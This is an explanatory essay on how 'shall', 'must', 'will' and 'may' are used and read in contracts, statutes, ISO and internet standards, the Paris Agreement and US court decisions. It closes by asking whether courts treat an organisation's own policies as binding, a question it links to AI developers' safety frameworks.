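Garner argues that "will" is the ordinary American verb of promise and that nobody misuses it the way lawyers misuse "shall", for example when they write "shall" but mean "may". He also finds "must" bossy in a private agreement. In a passage that Adams Drafting quotes, he doubts that a lawyer for Ford, drafting a joint venture agreement with a Japanese carmaker, would repeatedly write "Ford must".

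Adams asks why the verb should depend on how well known the parties are, and says he has never met a drafter of business contracts who uses one verb for the client and another for the other side. Garner's model lease does this, using "we will" for the landlord and "you must" for the tenant. Adams accepts that this may work for consumers. He also finds "must" bossy, so he and Garner disagree less about tone than they appear to in their exchanges.

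Adams objects that using "will" for duties would make it mark both duties and future events. Garner holds that good drafting seldom needs the future tense. Both positions are consistent. Garner would write that an agreement "terminates" when a share price falls below $1.00, which leaves "will" almost free to mark duties. Adams would write "will terminate", so he needs another verb for duties. A contract that uses "will" for duties, as Garner does, and also for future events, as Adams does, has the ambiguity that Adams warns about.

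Other specialists are divided too. Busk reports that Tina Stark and George Kuney prefer "shall" but accept "will" from drafters who use it consistently. In *"Shall" vs. "will"* (University of Texas School of Law, 2005), Wayne Schiess recommends "will" unless readers could take the sentence as merely describing the future. Busk describes a 2014 Texas case in which a marina's tenant and a county water district disputed whether a clause with "will" created an obligation. The court decided that it did not, based on the relationship between the landlord, the tenant and the marina's customers, not on the choice of "will" over "shall".

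### Adams's case for keeping "shall"

Adams's 2014 article in Australian Corporate Lawyer makes three main points against banning "shall" from business contracts. One is that the words that replace it also take on several meanings. If drafters use "must" for every obligation, it expresses a duty in "the company must reimburse the consultant" but a condition in "to exercise the option, Acme must timely submit the option notice".

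Adams's own scheme doesn't avoid this overlap, since he too uses "must" for both conditions and some obligations. But keeping "shall" for a party's own duties reduces the number of sentences in which a reader could confuse the two. That is a reasonable benefit, though a smaller one than giving each verb a single meaning would bring.

Adams also argues that dropping "shall" doesn't make drafters careful. He found that Australian contracts without the word still switched haphazardly between "agrees to", "will" and "must". The evidence is thin, since Adams Drafting's *Reflections on Australian Contract Drafting* describes the sample as a "handful" of contracts from big firms and names this pattern in only one of them. Some of the others used "shall" as often as American contracts do. A few examples are enough to show that a ban doesn't guarantee careful drafting, but not whether the contracts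 would have been worse with "shall". In the same post, Adams also praises Australian big-firm contracts as mostly free of the faults he sees in American ones.

Drafters probably still mix the verbs. Mallesons' *What is the difference between 'shall', 'will' and 'must'?* (2026), a note by an Australian law firm, warns that contracts often use the three words interchangeably, which can suggest differences nobody intended. The firm agrees with Asprey on which verb to use, describing "must" as the clearest way to impose a binding obligation.

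Finally, Adams argues that warnings about litigation are "overblown" for business contracts. He checked *Words and Phrases* and found that most of the cases on "shall" concerned statutes. He gives no tally, but if he is right, the long entry is weak evidence about contracts. He added in 2014 that he had never seen anyone argue, even unsuccessfully, that a "shall" in a business contract meant "may" or "should". In the contract disputes he knew of, the parties usually disagreed over whether a clause was an obligation or a condition, and "must" would not have helped.

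The claim that nobody had made the argument was too strong. Kimble's essay had already listed a 1988 case on whether an agreement that jurisdiction and venue in any dispute "shall be in California" was mandatory or permissive. Adams himself reported another example in *Revisiting the "Shall" Wars* (Adams Drafting, 2017). Under an agreement between participants in California's electricity market, the parties "shall" negotiate in good faith before turning to arbitration and other dispute procedures. When Sempra sought arbitration in 2004, PacifiCorp objected that Sempra had not met that requirement. The court held that "shall" could reasonably mean "should" and ordered arbitration.

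JD Supra's *No obligation imposed by use of shall* describes a third dispute, which is harder to classify. Under the agreement, one company paid another a fee for each legal claim it referred. The court refused to read the clause as requiring a minimum number of referrals, or even a reasonable number. "Must" would probably have made no difference, because the contract would still not have specified how many claims the company had to refer.

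Adams kept his advice after learning of the Sempra decision. It was the only opinion he had found in which a court read a contractual "shall" as "should", and he thinks that a "must" with two uses would be riskier. He also notes that the court relied on one case about a statute and on Garner's dictionary, so Garner's warnings about "shall" helped to produce the kind of decision Garner warns about. It is plausible that such decisions are rare for business contracts. But neither Adams nor his critics offer a count of contract disputes by verb, so nobody in this debate has shown that one verb is safer than another.

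### What official drafters decided

Official drafters have mostly followed Asprey. According to *Shall Must Go*, the Attorney-General of Victoria instructed the state's legislative drafters in 1985 to impose obligations with "must". By 1992 the drafting offices of New South Wales and the Australian federal government were also using "must", and occasionally "is to" or "is required to".

The federal drafters' manual from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2013) prescribes "must" for obligations and offers "is to" as a gentler form. It adds that drafters need not hesitate to write "must" for ministers or the Governor-General, since "shall" was acceptable in the past. For declarations, it prescribes the present tense, as in "The Authority consists of 10 members."

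British drafting guidance is more flexible. The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Drafting guidance* (2024), which covers bills in the UK Parliament, states that "Office policy is to avoid the use of the legislative 'shall'". It allows exceptions, for example when a drafter inserts text into an Act that already uses the word. It gives no reasons of its own and refers drafters to a textbook. The Scottish Government's *Drafting Matters!* similarly recommends "must" or "is to" for obligations.

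In the United States, the federal judges' revision had removed "shall" from the civil, criminal, appellate and evidence rules by 2012, apart from Rule 56. Garner illustrates the change with Rule 10(b), where "All averments of claim or defense shall be made in numbered paragraphs" became "A party must state its claims or defenses in numbered paragraphs". The new sentence is clearly better, but "must" accounts for only part of the improvement, because the revisers also named the person who has to act and replaced "averments".

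The September 2025 version of *Shall and must*, the US government's plain-language guidance, told drafters to 'Use "must" not "shall" to impose requirements'. It quotes Kimble, who argues that lawyers misuse "shall", that it causes litigation and that nobody says it. He sounds firmer there than in 1992, when he doubted that "must" would reduce litigation much. The guidance also reports that British Columbia, Alberta and Manitoba amended their interpretation statutes to make "must" imperative.

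Most of these decisions concern legislation and court rules, so they don't conflict with Adams's advice on business contracts. But Adams Drafting's *Another Skirmish in the "Shall" Wars* describes a US Federal Aviation Administration writing order that requires "must" even in contracts. Some legislatures also still use "shall", as California's did in Senate Bill 53.

### Consistency and stated consequences

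Adams concedes in the same post that the choice of verb is a judgement call. Both sides care more about whether drafters use their chosen verb consistently. Garner's case against "shall" rests largely on the presumption that a word keeps its meaning throughout a document, which lawyers violate by using "shall" in several senses. After reviewing both camps, Busk advises drafters to choose "shall" or "will", define it and stick to it. Canada's federal justice department warns against using "must" and "shall" in the same Act, because readers might look for a difference between them. The British exception for older Acts presumably has the same purpose, since a single "must" among many uses of "shall" would encourage readers to look for a difference.

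Both sides also accept that no verb can specify what happens after a breach. Asprey writes that drafters who want precision should state the consequences, and credits Kimble with the same point. Kimble offers a one-sentence example for a set of procedural rules, under which failing to meet a requirement invalidates the proceedings unless the requirement is mainly a matter of form or the court finds a good excuse. Adams considers disputes over whether a clause is an obligation or a condition typical of contracts, and these also arise because the contract doesn't state the result of non-compliance.

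The commenter who gave the quorum example describes a drafter who called to ask about replacing "shall" with "must". It turned out that everyone involved agreed that a certain thing had to happen, but they hadn't agreed on what would follow if it didn't.

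## What changes when a document's verbs have fixed meanings?

Technical standards routinely define their verbs, as Kimble proposed for some legal documents. The people who write standards for helmets or internet protocols agree beforehand on what "shall" and "should" mean. Treaty negotiators have no such definitions, but they have used the verbs in the same way for so long that they all know the difference. These texts show how much a reader can learn from a verb when its meaning is settled, and they are a useful benchmark for AI developers' safety frameworks, which don't define their verbs.

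### "Shall" and "must" in ISO standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a set of drafting rules, the ISO/IEC Directives. In Part 2, "shall" marks a requirement, meaning objectively verifiable criteria that anyone claiming conformance with the document must meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the drafters consider particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses possibility or ability.

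ISO standards use "shall" differently from the way Adams recommends for contracts. The invented sentence "The chin strap shall be at least 15 millimetres wide" fails the has-a-duty test, because a strap has no duties. It works in an ISO standard because it describes what a helmet has to be like before its maker can claim that the helmet meets the standard. A maker who uses narrower straps breaks no duty but can't make that claim.

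The Directives reserve "must" for cases where drafters need to mention a legal duty or a physical constraint. ISO's advice to standards writers explains that a standard is not allowed to require compliance with the law, because everyone has to obey the law while using a standard is voluntary. A "must" in an ISO standard therefore adds no requirement of its own. Martorana's contract clause about companies that "must pay an excise tax" used the word in the same way.

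The IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes the standards behind Wi-Fi, also restricts "will". Drafters may use it only in statements of fact, according to a copy of its manual, *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*. A reader who sees "The device will restart" in an IEEE standard can therefore take it as a description of what happens, not a promise.

### Capital letters in internet standards

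The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops the internet's protocols and publishes them in a series of documents called Requests for Comments (RFCs). *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), better known as RFC 2119, defines a set of verbs and adjectives for this series. Authors who want the definitions to apply include a standard sentence near the start of their document.

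| Meaning | ISO/IEC Directives | RFC 2119 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | shall | MUST, SHALL, REQUIRED |
| Recommendation | should | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED |
| Permission or option | may | MAY, OPTIONAL |
| Possibility or ability | can | not defined |
| Constraint from outside the document | must | not defined |

The two schemes differ on "must", so a reader has to know which one the drafters followed. OASIS, a consortium that develops software standards, lets each specification's writers choose either scheme but forbids mixing them.

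Bradner's SHOULD is stronger than ordinary advice because it makes compliance the default. It allows that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore" the item, but anyone who does so must first understand the full implications and weigh them carefully. Suppose a specification states that a device SHOULD encrypt its logs. The maker of a sensor with a tiny processor could have a good reason to leave encryption out, while another maker might simply forget it. Only the first has respected the SHOULD, but Bradner doesn't require implementers to record their reasons, so the two products look the same from outside.

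Under RFC 2119, even MAY creates a requirement. Vendors are free to include or leave out an optional feature, but their software MUST still be able to work with software from vendors that chose differently.

Bradner wrote that authors "often" capitalise these words, which left readers unsure how to interpret a lower-case "must". His own text says that the key words "must be used with care and sparingly" and, in the next sentence, that they "MUST only be used" where they are needed for systems to work together or to limit harm. It isn't obvious whether the first instruction is weaker than the second. Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174; Leiba, 2017) settled the matter. The words have their defined meanings only in capitals, and in lower case they are ordinary English.

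That rule also addresses some of Asprey's and Adams's objections to defining everyday verbs, because a drafter can use capitals for the defined sense and lower case for the ordinary one. But changing the capitalization can then change the substance of a document. OASIS warns that turning "must" into "MUST" alters what a specification requires and may call for a new public review.

Leiba adds that authors don't have to use the key words, and that a lot of text without them still states requirements. Searching an RFC for the capitalized key words will therefore miss some of what an implementer has to do.

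The video advertising standard VAST 4.3 shows what happens when drafters use these verbs without defining them. It sets out, among other things, which reports a video player has to send to advertisers' servers. Because it doesn't adopt RFC 2119, Chaudhary (2026), in *Do Open-Source Video Ad Clients Follow VAST 4.3?*, had to decide how strong each of 108 requirements was. For 23 of them, the grades don't follow the text's literal wording. In one place, the main text has "should" where a note for implementers has "must". Chaudhary counted 83 breaches of must-level requirements across eight configurations of open-source software, but other readings of the disputed passages gave totals from 63 to 84 for the same software behavior.

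### Do implementers follow MUST more often than SHOULD?

If the defined levels guide behaviour, implementers ought to break fewer MUST rules than SHOULD rules. *Who's Breaking the Rules?* (Rautenstrauch and Stock, 2024) studies HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It doesn't compare the two levels, but its published results allow a rough comparison.

Researchers collected 106 rules whose violations would show in a server's responses, then tested nine server programs and 9,990 live websites, of which 9,468 were reachable. They left out MAY rules because a server can't violate an optional rule. On the live sites, they also skipped tests that involved malformed requests, to avoid causing damage. That left 33 rules at the MUST level, 24 at the SHOULD level and 38 about syntax for those sites.

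| | MUST level | SHOULD level |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tested on live sites | 33 | 24 |
| Rules that at least one site broke | 20 (61%) | 18 (75%) |
| Average number of sites breaking each rule | 443 | 1,163 |
| The same average without two SHOULD rules on encrypted connections | 443 | 530 |

The difference is in the expected direction but is weak evidence. Two SHOULD rules about moving visitors to encrypted connections, which 8,440 and 7,822 sites broke, account for most of the gap. A single MUST rule accounts for half of all MUST-level breaches. More than half of the MUST rules had at most one violator each, and half of the SHOULD rules had at most six. The two groups of rules also cover different things, so the MUST rules may just be easier to follow. Some sites may also have had a valid reason to depart from a SHOULD rule, in which case they did nothing wrong.

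Chaudhary's results differ slightly in the other direction. The same eight configurations had 83 deviations from 58 must-level requirements (about 1.4 per requirement) and 47 from 39 should-level ones (about 1.2). This comparison is even rougher, because some of the software leaves part of the work to other programs and Chaudhary had to assign the levels.

Even a MUST doesn't guarantee compliance. *MUST, SHOULD, DON'T CARE* (Kosek, Blöcher and colleagues, 2020) tested basic MUST requirements of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. Of six implementations, only Linux and a small one called lwIP passed all eight tests, while Windows and macOS failed one each. In scans of the wider internet, about 3.5% of cases showed no verification of checksums, which detect corrupted data. The paper notes that verification takes computing time, which gives implementers an incentive to skip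 it.

A document with many SHOULDs probably leads to more varied implementations. Researchers compared 15 implementations of QUIC, a newer protocol that does a similar job to TCP, and found that conformance differed widely. About half of the key words they tracked were SHOULD or SHOULD NOT. *A Quic(k) Security Overview* (2023) attributes the differences to the protocol's complexity and its many optional requirements, though the comparison can't separate the two causes.

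The definitions clearly let outsiders identify a breach. Rautenstrauch and Stock used the key words to find rules they could test, and the operators of a site that failed a MUST test couldn't reply that the sentence only stated a plan.

### The "shall" that nearly stopped the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 defines a few terms, such as "Party", but none of its verbs. Diplomatic practice determines how binding each verb is, and disagreement over one verb nearly prevented the deal on the last day of the talks.

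On 12 December 2015, the American delegation found that Article 4.4 of the draft Paris Agreement said developed countries "shall" continue to take the lead by adopting economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, while the next sentence said developing countries "should" continue to increase their efforts. E&E News' *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* places the "shall" on line 36 of page 21. The Americans called it a clerical error, and Secretary of State John Kerry said the United States could not support the agreement unless the word was changed.

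A post on the American law blog Balkinization, *the last minute correction to paris* (2015), explains why the word mattered. "Should" made the sentence a nonbinding goal, which the President could accept alone. "Shall" would have made it an obligation to cut emissions, and the administration would have faced pressure to seek the consent of the Senate, where it had little hope of winning the required two-thirds. The French hosts reportedly warned that reopening the text could make the whole deal fail, since India and others wanted changes too.

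The hosts avoided a debate by treating the change as a correction. According to the Third World Network's *Paris Update No. 17* (2015), the secretariat read it out as a "technical correction" and nobody raised it from the floor. Some developing countries were unhappy because the new wording put developed and developing countries on the same legal footing. The Democratic Republic of Congo's lead envoy, Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, said "nobody's buying that" about the claim that the original wording was a typo, as quoted in Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*.

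Whether or not "shall" was a slip, the episode is good evidence that the negotiators shared an understanding that "shall" and "should" differ. If they had thought the words interchangeable, the Americans would not have threatened to leave, and the developing countries would not have minded the change. The negotiators also used the difference deliberately elsewhere. Under Article 13.9, developed countries "shall" report on the support they give, while other countries that provide support "should" do so. The article appears in UNFCCC's *editorial corrections to the text*, a list from the UN climate secretariat.

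### How lawyers grade the Agreement's verbs

The international lawyers Lavanya Rajamani and Daniel Bodansky each published an analysis of the Agreement's legal character in 2016. Both conclude that it is a binding treaty but that many of its sentences create no legal obligation. Rajamani divides its provisions into hard obligations, soft obligations and non-obligations. A provision's category depends largely on its verb, roughly as follows.

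| Verb | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" national contributions (4.2) | Obligation |
| will | Each new contribution "will represent a progression" beyond the last (4.3) | Strong expectation |
| should | Developed countries "should continue taking the lead" (4.4) | Recommendation |
| aim to | Parties "aim to reach global peaking" of emissions (4.1) | Shared goal |
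| may | A party "may at any time adjust" its contribution to make it more ambitious (4.11) | Permission |

Here "will" means that the parties expect each other's plans to become more ambitious, but they chose not to write "shall". Child would read "will" in a contract as a promise, and in the European Union's Code of Practice it states a requirement. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, however, the International Court of Justice held that parties have an obligation to prepare "successive and progressive" contributions. The court drew on the Agreement as a whole, and its conclusion makes progression look more like a duty than the verb alone suggests.

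Besides the verb, Rajamani also considers whom a provision addresses, how precise it is and whether any institution checks compliance. Article 4.2 shows why the wording around the verb matters, since each party "shall" prepare a contribution "that it intends to achieve". Parties must therefore prepare a contribution but aren't obliged to achieve its targets.

### Why readers can rely on these verbs

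A shared definition helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the Australian Department of Finance found that readers sometimes ignore definitions. Technical standards have an advantage because the same people see the same definitions in many documents. ISO encourages its writers to study the rules on verbs before drafting, and a programmer who has implemented one RFC already knows what SHOULD means in the next.

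Those readers also complain when the text is wrong. Kosek and colleagues note that the core TCP specification had gathered more than 25 accepted corrections. Rautenstrauch and Stock noticed that one web security specification advised against a practice that was in effect the same as the one it recommended. After they reported this, the standards body removed the advice. In Paris the readers had even more power, since each government could refuse to join. A drafter who expects such scrutiny has good reason to choose carefully between "shall" and "should".

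A rule can require very little even when its verb has a settled meaning. Article 7.9 of the Paris Agreement states that "Each Party shall, as appropriate, engage in adaptation planning processes", meaning planning for the effects of climate change. The "shall" creates an ordinary treaty obligation, but each government largely decides what is appropriate, and almost any planning counts as engaging in it. It is therefore hard to imagine a government clearly breaking the rule. The sentence would make a poor ISO requirement because it has no objective criterion to check.

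Experiments with AI agents suggest the same thing. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tested whether RFC 2119 key words help a language model follow written workplace procedures. Across 12 domains, rewritten procedures raised one model's success rate from 61% to 83%, although part of the gain didn't come from carrying out the steps. In early trials, adding only the key words had made almost no difference. The versions that worked also specified which tool to use at each step, the thresholds for each decision and what to do in unusual cases.

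## How do courts read "shall", "must" and "may"?

Unlike internet standards, most statutes and contracts don't define their verbs, so judges have to decide how much force a disputed "shall" has. American judges usually start by assuming that "shall" imposes a duty and "may" gives a choice, but they have often set that assumption aside for "shall". Kimble read a hundred cases for his 1992 essay and found "no order and not a lot of certainty" in them.

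### A presumption with many exceptions

Kimble concluded that "shall" creates, at most, a presumption that a duty is absolute. He lists six grounds on which courts have overcome it:

- a strict reading would defeat what the legislature intended
- the provision only guides officials in their work or gives them a timetable
- its purpose isn't to protect anyone's rights
- it isn't essential to the aim of the statute
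- it doesn't state what follows from a violation
- a strict reading would infringe the separation of powers

Several of these grounds would apply to many provisions. Legislatures often direct an official to act without stating a consequence for failing to do so. Lewenstein gives the example of a commissioner who "shall begin rulemaking" by a certain date, where the only consequence of missing it is legislators' annoyance. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in 1974 that courts may treat a statute without stated consequences as "directory", a weaker kind of duty. In 1965, it had decided that it could disregard the state's statutory definition of "shall" as mandatory where the legislature seemed to intend something else.

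Kimble sorts most of the disputes into two groups. In one, the parties disagree about whether anyone has to act at all, and the court decides whether the provision is mandatory or permissive. In the junkyard case, for example, the court in effect read "shall" as "may" and let the supervisors refuse a licence.

In the other group, the duty exists and the parties disagree about what follows from a breach. Breaching a "mandatory" provision invalidates what was done, while breaching a "directory" one normally doesn't. An Iowa statute gave drivers who had lost their licences a hearing "within 20 days" of asking for one. In *Taylor v. Department of Transportation* (1977), the state's Supreme Court held that missing the deadline didn't invalidate the revocation unless the delay had prejudiced the driver's case. In 1982, a Maryland court wrote that when a court rule uses "shall", the court "jolly-well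 means for it to be done", but the trial judge still had some discretion over whether to dismiss a case for breaking the rule.

Kimble compares a directory provision to "should", or something a little stronger. An official who misses a directory deadline has therefore done something wrong, even if nobody can undo the decision, but one who declines to use a permissive power has not. Courts tend to blur directory and permissive provisions. Cooney describes a 2006 case from the same Pennsylvania court that decided the junkyard dispute. An ordinance stated that a code official "shall employ the necessary labor and materials" to carry out required work. The court found no mandatory duty. It explained that this "shall" signified the future tense, gave the official authority to act, and was "directory, not mandatory". The court didn't need to choose among these three meanings (a forecast, a permission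 and a weak duty) once it had rejected a mandatory duty.

Courts do not always read "must" as mandatory either. Kimble cites five decisions in which courts held that it was not, and several more in which judges remarked that it could be directory or even mean "may". But courts can also apply "must" strictly, as the Queensland court did to the apartment developer.

Courts now have much less trouble with "may", though they took some time to agree that it is ordinarily permissive. According to Cooney, a Wisconsin court in 1859 called the word "a fruitful source of difficulty", because judges in England and America had read it as compulsory in some statutes. In 1933 an Iowa court described its ordinary meaning as "undoubtedly permissive". Courts still allow exceptions when the structure or purpose of a statute clearly shows that "may" is compulsory, but they seldom find one.

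### Two cases in which "shall" was not enough

In 1991 Dirk Lamagno, an American drug enforcement agent, drove into another car in Barranquilla, Colombia. The people in the other car sued him in the United States, alleging that he had been drunk. By statute, once the Attorney General certifies that a federal employee was acting within the scope of the job, the United States "shall be substituted as the party defendant". This usually helps the injured person, because the government can afford to pay. But the government is immune from claims that arise abroad, so here the substitution would have ended the case.

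In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), people injured in a car accident sued Lamagno, a federal employee. The government certified that he had been acting within the scope of his job, and a statute said that the United States "shall" then replace him as defendant. The injured people wanted a court to check whether the certificate was right, but Lamagno argued that "shall" left the court nothing to check. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four. In a footnote, the Court said that "shall" generally means "must", but that legal writers "sometimes use, or misuse" it to mean "should", "will" or even "may". Its example was a procedural rule under which a pretrial order "shall be modified only to prevent manifest injustice". The rule allows a judge to modify the order but doesn't require it.

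The footnote probably had little effect on the outcome, since the majority never said which of these meanings the disputed "shall" had. It found both sides' readings of the statute plausible and relied on a strong presumption that Congress intends courts to review official decisions. It also worried about a conflict of interest, because a government lawyer could protect a colleague by signing the certificate, at no cost to the government, and leave the injured people with nothing. Even the Attorney General argued for review. The four dissenters, one vote short of a majority, thought "shall" was normally uncompromising. They also made the good argument that an earlier statute had expressly provided for review while this one did not.

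Ten years later, "shall" failed to create an obligation in a case where the legislature had tried to limit police discretion. A Colorado statute stated that a police officer "shall arrest" a person who has violated a restraining order, or seek a warrant if an arrest is impractical. According to Jessica Gonzales's complaint, her estranged husband took their three daughters in June 1999 in violation of such an order. She contacted the police repeatedly from about 7:30 p.m. until after midnight, but they told her to wait, and he murdered the girls.

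Gonzales sued the town, arguing that the statute entitled her to enforcement and that the Constitution forbade the town to deprive her of it without due process. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected her claim by seven votes to two. The majority doubted that Colorado had made enforcement mandatory, because police discretion has long coexisted with statutes that seem to require arrests. It wanted "some stronger indication" from the legislature than "shall arrest". It also found the duty too vague, since Gonzales had not specified whether the officers had to arrest her husband, seek a warrant or use every reasonable means. Even if enforcement had been mandatory, she would not necessarily have had a personal right to it.

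The New York Times reported that the dissenters considered the removal of police discretion "integral" to the way Colorado and other states had tried to fix weak enforcement in domestic violence cases. It is hard to see what stronger verb Colorado could have chosen, since "must arrest" means much the same as "shall arrest". The majority's last objection was that the statute let a protected person "initiate" some contempt proceedings but did not mention any power to demand an arrest, and the drafters would have needed a different sentence to satisfy it.

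### Three cases in which the verb kept its ordinary meaning

In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously read "shall" as a strict requirement. Congress had required the Department of Veterans Affairs to set annual goals for buying from veteran-owned small businesses. Under the same statute, a contracting officer "shall award" contracts through a competition restricted to those businesses if at least two are likely to bid and the price is fair. The Department bought an emergency notification service for four medical centres from a company not owned by veterans, without checking for veteran-owned bidders.

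A federal appeals court had accepted that the Department could stop using the restricted competition once it met its goals, because the phrase "for purposes of meeting the goals" appears at the start of the provision. The Supreme Court held that this phrase announced an aim and did not limit the duty. The neighbouring subsections confirmed the Court's reading. They use "may" for two exceptions, which suggests that Congress chose "shall" deliberately. They also contain the same phrase about goals, so on the Department's reading the exceptions would also have lapsed when it met its goals.

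The duty was much more definite than the one in Castle Rock, because an officer either restricts the competition or doesn't. But the Court did not decide how thoroughly the Department has to search for veteran-owned businesses.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024), delivery drivers sued their employer, then accepted that the dispute belonged in arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court. Under the Federal Arbitration Act, a court "shall on application of one of the parties stay the trial" until the arbitration is over, but the trial court dismissed the case. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Supreme Court Rules District Courts Must Issue Stays Pending Arbitration* (2024), six federal appeals courts had held that a stay was compulsory, while four had allowed judges to dismiss if the whole dispute was going to arbitration.

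The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the six. It wrote that when the statute has "shall ... stay", "the court must do so" (quoted in Sidley's *US Supreme Court Cases Sent to Arbitration Must Be Stayed Not Dismissed*, 2024). But much of the argument was about the meaning of "stay". The employer contended that a judge could "stay" a case by dismissing it, and the Court answered that a stay has long meant a temporary suspension. Dismissal would also have allowed an immediate appeal, which Congress had tried to prevent. "Shall" mattered more to the employer's fallback argument that judges have an inherent power to dismiss, because the Court held that a statutory command overrides that power.

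The official summary of Spizzirri quotes a 1998 decision in which "shall" "creates an obligation impervious to judicial discretion", but it omits the word "normally" before "creates". *Interpretation (shall/may)* (Borel, 2018) reproduces a passage from another Supreme Court opinion that includes the word. Given Lamagno and Castle Rock, the version with "normally" is more accurate.

*Biden v. Texas* (2022) concerned whether the government's failure to meet a "shall" turned a related "may" into a duty. Under the immigration statute, certain people who arrive at the border "shall be detained" while their cases are pending. If they came by land from Mexico, the government "may return" them there to wait. The government had never had enough space to detain everyone, and by the end of 2020 it had placed 68,039 people in a programme that used this power to return them. When the Biden administration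 ended the programme, Texas and Missouri argued that the government had to return people it could not detain.

Two lower courts agreed with the states, but the U.S. Supreme Court (2022) did not. It held that the word "may" "clearly connotes" discretion, particularly when "shall" appears nearby. Congress could easily have added that the government must return people whenever it fails to detain them. The verb was probably decisive, although Law & Crime reports that the Chief Justice also wanted to avoid intruding on diplomacy with Mexico.

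The "shall" in the same statute helped the states less. *Supreme Court Decides Biden v. Texas* explains that the Court assumed the government was violating the detention requirement, but still held that it did not have to return anyone. According to a footnote, failing to do what a statute requires with "shall" breaks the law, but whether the programme had to continue is a separate question.

### What the tobacco farmers stood to lose

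In contracts, a "shall" that clearly requires something can be either a promise or a condition, and in Kimble's tobacco case a claim for $35,738.92 depended on the difference. The Howards, a father and two sons in North Carolina, had insured the tobacco on six farms with the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government agency. After heavy rain in 1973, they sold what they could, reported the loss on time and made the claim. They ploughed the stalks under to sow rye, which would preserve the soil. Paragraph 5(f) of the policy provided that the stalks "shall not be destroyed" before an inspection.

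Suppose the insurer could show that losing the stalks had cost it $3,000. If 5(f) was a promise, the insurer could deduct that sum from a fully proven claim, and the Howards would still collect about $32,700. If 5(f) was a condition, they would get nothing, even if everyone agreed that rain had ruined the crop.

The trial judge chose the harsher reading in *Howard v. Federal Crop Insurance* (Eastern District of North Carolina, 1974), relying on a different paragraph, 5(b). That paragraph made it a "condition precedent" to payment that the farmers prove their loss and supply any other information the insurer required. The judge reasoned that access to the stalks was information of that kind.

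In *Howard v. Federal Crop Ins. Corp.* (1976), the Fourth Circuit reversed the lower court's decision, mainly because the policy used "condition precedent" in 5(b) but not in 5(f). It also cited the general rule against forfeitures and noted that courts read insurance policies against the insurer and treat doubtful words as a promise rather than a condition. The insurer had cited an earlier case in which a trucking company lost its theft cover after leaving a truck unattended with the alarm off. But every relevant paragraph of that policy used either "condition precedent" or "warranted", and both terms meant that a breach forfeited the cover.

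"Shall" could not have settled the dispute, because 5(b) uses it too ("It shall be a condition precedent"), and the appeals court read the two paragraphs as having opposite consequences for a farmer who failed to comply. Another court later listed more useful signals of a condition, including "if", "provided that" and "subject to". Even a clear promise may also be a condition, because under the rule quoted in Casebriefs' *Howard v. Federal Crop Ins. Corp*, the same words can sometimes create both. The appeals court sent the case back to the trial court, so the Howards' claim survived, but the amount they would receive was still undecided.

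### How informative is the verb in a professionally drafted text?

These cases make "shall" look less reliable than it is. People rarely go to court over a sentence that both sides understand, and the Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts have disagreed, as they had in Lamagno and Spizzirri. Lewenstein cites more than 1,775 appellate cases on "shall", but even these are few compared with the number of times the word appears in American statutes and contracts. Kimble himself expects that parties "will almost always carry out their duties anyway". Nobody has measured how often judges would read a "shall" randomly chosen from a statute book as less than mandatory, but the share is surely far lower than in the cases that lawyers collect.

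In a statute written by trained drafters, "may" is very good evidence of a choice, and "shall" or "must" is good evidence that someone has to act. The evidence of a duty is strongest when the sentence names a definite act and the drafters used "may" elsewhere for choices, as in Kingdomware. It is weaker for officials such as the police, who have traditionally decided for themselves when to act. These verbs reveal little about who can enforce a duty or the consequences of a breach.

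A court's reading also depends heavily on how carefully the drafters used the verb in the rest of the document. One reason the Pennsylvania court gave for excusing the code official was that drafters overuse "shall" and don't examine it critically. Cooney warns that the publishing contract uses "shall" to grant a choice so often that a judge could doubt its other uses of the word in the same way.

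## When do courts treat an organisation's own policy as a promise?

Courts can assume that a statute or a negotiated contract binds somebody, but when an organisation writes a policy by itself, they first have to decide whether the policy binds the organisation. American courts have decided this question for personnel manuals, corporate codes of conduct and prison rules, which are the nearest legal precedents for AI developers' safety frameworks. The comparison is imperfect because the people who sued were employees, shareholders and prisoners, not members of the general public.

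### A personnel manual written mostly in "should"

Richard Woolley joined the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in New Jersey in 1969 as head of an engineering section. He had no written contract, but about a month later he received and read the company's personnel manual. In 1978, after he wrote a report on piping problems in one of the company's buildings, his supervisors told him that a manager had lost confidence in him and asked him to resign. He refused twice, and the company fired him. Woolley sued, arguing that the manual allowed the company to fire him only for a good reason and only after following certain procedures.

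In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche, Inc.* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an implied promise in an employer's manual to fire people only for cause can bind the employer unless the manual contains a clear and prominent disclaimer. Under the traditional American rule, an employer can fire someone hired for no fixed period "at will", meaning at any time and for any reason. Two lower courts had ruled for the company under that rule, and the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously reversed them.

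The verbs in the manual did little to support Woolley's case. Its termination provisions, which the court reprinted, do not contain "shall". The part headed "Policy" begins "It is the policy of Hoffmann-La Roche to retain" employees who work well, but only "to the extent consistent with company requirements". Before firing someone for poor performance, managers "should consider" whether the employee knew about the problem and had enough time and help to fix it. "Must" appears in one sentence about disciplinary procedures and another about paperwork. Under Adams's categories, most of this wording would express a recommendation or an intention. The company argued that it had only expressed its "philosophy", a word the manual used.

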